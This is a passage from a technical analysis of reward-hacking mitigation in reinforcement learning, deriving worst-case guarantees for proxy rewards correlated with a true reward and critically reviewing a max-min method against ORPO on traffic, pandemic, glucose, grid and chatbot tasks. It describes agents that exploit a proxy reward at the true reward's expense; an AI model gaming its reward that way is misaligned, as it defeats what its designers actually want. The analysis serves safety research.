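$$z = r\,\tilde z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;w,$$

where $w$ has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only $w$.

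1. The part along the proxy gives the agent a gain of $r m$, which the adversary cannot change.
2. The relative change in visits, $d/\mu - 1$, splits in the same way into $m\,\tilde z$ and a remainder $\ell$. Only $\ell$ affects what the agent earns from $w$, because $w$ is uncorrelated with the proxy.
3. The whole change has squared length $\chi^2$, so by Pythagoras's theorem $\ell$ has squared length $\chi^2-m^2$. The adversary does the most harm by pointing $w$ directly against $\ell$.

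The guaranteed gain is therefore

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2},$$

and the worst reward is

$$z_{\text{worst}} = r\,\tilde z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{d/\mu - 1 - m\,\tilde z}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}}.$$

For a given proxy reward, the worst reward falls as the ratio $d/\mu$ rises, unless $m$ is so large that the proxy accounts for the whole change. The adversary thus targets the states that the agent visits more often than the reference policy does, which are not necessarily the states it visits most.

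The adversary can change rewards without limit in states the reference policy never visits. A reward of minus one million there leaves the mean, the variance and the correlation unchanged. An agent that spends even a thousandth of its time in such states can therefore lose any amount of reward.

### Three states

Suppose there are three states, and the reference policy visits them equally often. The proxy gives them rewards of $\sqrt{1.5}\cdot(1,0,-1)$, which has mean zero and variance 1, so call them high, middle and low. Let $r=0.4$. With three states there is only one direction at right angles to both the proxy and a constant reward, and $w$ can point either way along it. The adversary therefore has just two rewards to choose from:

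| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| One possible true reward | 1.14 | −1.30 | 0.16 |
| The other possible true reward | −0.16 | 1.30 | −1.14 |

An agent that trusts the proxy stays in the high state. The adversary then chooses the reward in the last row, and the agent earns −0.16, less than the reference policy's average of 0. An agent with visits of $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ earns 0.33 under either reward, and no other visits guarantee more. The difference between its visits and the reference policy's is proportional to the proxy, so $\ell$ is zero and the adversary cannot lower the agent's reward.

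For this agent, the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is only 0.17. Maximizing their bound would also give a slightly different policy, which spends 69% of its time in the high state and guarantees 0.30. Their bound is always at least half the exact guarantee when both are positive. It is close to half when $r$ is small and the visits change in proportion to the proxy, as they do here.

But the same policies are safe under both formulas. If $\psi$ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and $\varphi$ the angle between the proxy and the change in visits, the exact guarantee equals $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\cos(\psi+\varphi)$. Both this guarantee and the older bound are positive when the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. With $r=0.4$, $\psi$ is about 66 degrees, so to be safe the agent must change its visits in a direction within 24 degrees of the proxy. Staying in the high state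 changes them in a direction 30 degrees from the proxy, so it is not safe under either formula.

The dynamics may not allow any such change. Suppose chance sends the agent to the low state a third of the time, whatever it does. The agent can then only move time from the middle state to the high one, a change at 60 degrees to the proxy. This raises the proxy return, but it raises the true return a great deal under one of the possible rewards and lowers it under the other. The best guarantee therefore comes from copying the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every $r$ below 1 there are problems in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, but their bound never rises above zero. Because the two formulas have the same sign, the exact guarantee cannot rise above zero in those problems either.

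A chatbot has more freedom because it can choose the probability of each response directly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives the exact solution for a chi-squared penalty in this case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the best probability of a response is its reference probability times

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r - c}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $c$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As the proxy reward falls, the ratio to the reference falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. In the three-state example, $\beta=\sqrt{1.5}$ gives ratios of 2, 1 and 0, which are the visits that guarantee 0.33.

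### Estimating the ratio of visits

Both methods need the ratio $d/\mu$, and both estimate it with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. If the agent visits a pair three times as often as the reference policy, the best answer is odds of three to one. The network outputs the logarithm of these odds, $h(s,a)$, and training minimizes

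$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[\log(1+e^{h})\big] + \mathbb E_d\big[\log(1+e^{-h})\big].$$

The minimum is at $e^h = d/\mu$, so minimizing gives the ratio directly, without estimating either table of visits separately. Gadot and colleagues' sampled update went wrong in that estimation step.

Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's published code hardly trains its discriminator. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, close to the $2\log 2$ (about 1.39) that a network would get by assigning even odds to every pair. When they gave the discriminator many more updates per round, its loss fell below 0.2. The extra updates raised training time from 5 to 10 hours in the traffic task and from 7 to 37 hours in the glucose task.

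However, a lower loss does not always mean a better estimate. If the agent visits the same places as the reference policy, the correct loss is 1.39. In the three-state example, the correct ratios for the robust agent give 1.10. A true loss of 0.2 would mean that the agent and the reference policy rarely visit the same places, which a penalty on leaving the reference should not produce. The network may also have memorized its samples, since it passes over each traffic batch 200 times.

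The researchers prove that with $n$ samples, the average error in the ratio shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that every ratio lies between two fixed positive limits, which rules out visits to states that the reference policy never reaches.

The rest of the method resembles ORPO. Each round estimates the ratio, computes the guarantee and updates the policy with PPO. The proof that the method approaches a stationary point assumes that the slope of the objective changes gradually. This assumption fails where $\chi^2=m^2$, an equality that holds for the reference policy and for the best policy in the three-state example.

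### Rewards built from known features

An adversary that can assign any reward to any state will find implausible rewards. The linear variant restricts it to weighted sums of known features, with non-negative weights. In the traffic task, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, so the adversary chooses three weights instead of a reward for every situation. A designer may be able to use these weights to identify the weakest part of the proxy.

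There is no general formula for the worst weights, so Liu and colleagues first mix the features into new ones that are uncorrelated over the reference policy's visits. Each weight then has a simple formula, and a numerical solver finds the remaining constants. But the ban on negative weights now applies to the mixtures rather than the original features, which is a different restriction. The squares of the reported weights mostly add up to about 1, as the method requires for weights on the mixtures, so each reported weight may apply to a mixture and not to speed or acceleration alone.

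The restriction can also leave the adversary very little choice. With three features, the conditions on the mean, variance and correlation allow at most two sets of weights, as in the three-state example, unless one condition is redundant.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues used versions of the same five tasks. The table gives the true reward in its original units and the worst-case gain in standard deviations. "More training" means ORPO with the better-trained discriminator.

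| Task | $r$ | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | More training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
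| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |

The max-min agents did far better than ORPO in the worst case in the traffic and pandemic tasks. ORPO earned a higher true reward in three tasks, and the max-min method did in two. For the chatbot, averaging five reward models gave a true reward of 16.12, lower than with either method.

Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, though, while the reference policy's worst case is exactly zero because its visits do not differ from the reference. Each trained agent is therefore worse than the reference policy by the measure the max-min method is meant to maximize, even in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, where training started from that policy. The method reduced the possible harm compared with ORPO, but these agents have no guarantee against reward hacking.

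The figures are doubtful. For a fixed policy, the formula implies that the traffic agent's worst case of −268 at $r=0.3$ should become about −281 at $r=0.1$ and −120 at $r=0.9$, but the paper reports −2,795 and −22. The numbers may still rank the methods correctly, but they are poor measurements of possible harm.

They also leave out the pairs for which the discriminator's output was infinite, which the researchers take to be pairs the reference policy never visits. In the traffic task, ORPO spent 0.04% of its time on such pairs, and the max-min agent spent none. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator found no such pairs for any method, but the researchers suspect it may have missed them.

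In the tomato grid, visits could be counted directly. ORPO with more training has the better worst case within the reference policy's coverage, but the max-min agent spends less time outside it (0.001% against 0.003%). The max-min agent does better overall only if the reward outside that coverage can fall below about −13,500 standard deviations.

The linear variant has more convincing results. Against an adversary restricted to the proxy's features, its worst-case gains were 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, the only positive figures for any method, while ORPO's were −0.69 and −2.41. When the adversary could instead use the features of the true reward, such as political cost, the linear variant's gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Because ORPO's traffic figure was only −0.69 against the restricted adversary, most of the −19,600 in the table comes from rewards that no combination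 of speed, acceleration and distance could produce.

### Choosing the correlation

The guarantee needs a value for $r$, but a designer who knew the true reward well enough to calculate $r$ would have little need for a proxy. Liu and colleagues trained agents with nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and say that they kept the one with the best worst-case return. They also compared methods by worst-case return, which favours their own method because ORPO's settings came from a search for the highest true reward.

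They also graded each agent at the $r$ it was trained with. A larger $r$ means a weaker adversary, so grades for agents trained with different $r$ are not comparable. In the glucose task, the agent trained with $r=0.9$ had the best grade, but the one trained with $r=0.8$ earned far more true reward (−33,300 against −48,200). In the tomato grid, they used $r=0.4$, although the agent trained with $r=0.2$ had a better worst case (−0.72) inside the reference policy's coverage. The agent trained with $r=0.4$ spent much less time outside that coverage and had the highest true reward of the nine agents.

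A poor choice of $r$ can leave an agent with less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic task, only the agents with $r=0.3$ and $r=0.4$ earned more than the reference. Across the four tasks for which the paper reports all nine values of $r$, the max-min agents beat the reference in 13 of 36 cases. A low $r$ should be safe because it is meant to keep the agent close to the reference policy, yet with $r=0.1$ the max-min agents fell below the reference in all four tasks. This again suggests that the problem lies in training rather than in the formula.

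ORPO was no more reliable when the researchers set its penalty from $r$ as the theory prescribes. It beat the reference in 15 of the 36 cases and never in the tomato grid, where its true reward stayed below 1. The reward of 9.10 in the table came from a separately tuned penalty.

If experts can score some of the reference policy's behaviour with the true reward, a designer can estimate $r$ and use the low end of its confidence interval, because for an agent that improves the proxy return, a guarantee at one value of $r$ also holds at every higher value. With 100 independent scores and a measured correlation of 0.4, a standard 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55. At $r=0.22$, the robust agent in the three-state example has a guaranteed gain of 0.18 instead of 0.33. But scores from the same run are not independent, and they don't measure the true reward in states the reference policy never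 visits. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimizing the largest regret over all values of $r$, but leave this to future work.

For some tasks, a visitation penalty like ORPO's may not work at any strength. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small grid worlds with three trained policies: a safe one that serves as the reference, one that hacks the proxy reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many of the ten runs per task, no positive penalty weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. A penalty strong enough to reject the hack also rejected the real improvement, because both took the agent away from the reference policy's usual states.

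### Spreading out or staying close

The norm budget and the state-entropy bonus of earlier sections reward an agent for spreading its visits, while these methods reward it for staying near the reference policy. The difference lies in where each adversary's changes are cheap. Gadot and colleagues allow a weight for each state-action pair in their budget. If the weights are the reference policy's visits and $p=2$, a budget of $\alpha$ means that the root-mean-square error of the proxy over those visits is at most $\alpha$. The agent's loss is then

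$$\alpha\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has the same square root in its bounds for language models. This term measures how much a policy can magnify a reward model's error by moving to responses that were rare in the training data.

If the reference policy visits every state equally often, as in the three-state example, staying close to it also means spreading visits evenly. With other reference policies, these two goals can conflict. In the two-route example, an unweighted 2-norm budget of 0.5 leads the agent to take A 57% of the time. If 0.5 is instead the root-mean-square error over a trusted policy's trips, the answer depends on that policy. The agent should take A 92% of the time if the trusted policy takes it on 90% of trips, but only 12% of the time if the trusted policy takes it on 10%, even though A has the higher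 nominal reward.

A designer who trusts the proxy only where people have already used it has reason to stay close to the trusted policy. That reason doesn't apply when facing an opponent with cameras or roadblocks, because the opponent can do damage on the route that policy uses most as easily as anywhere else.
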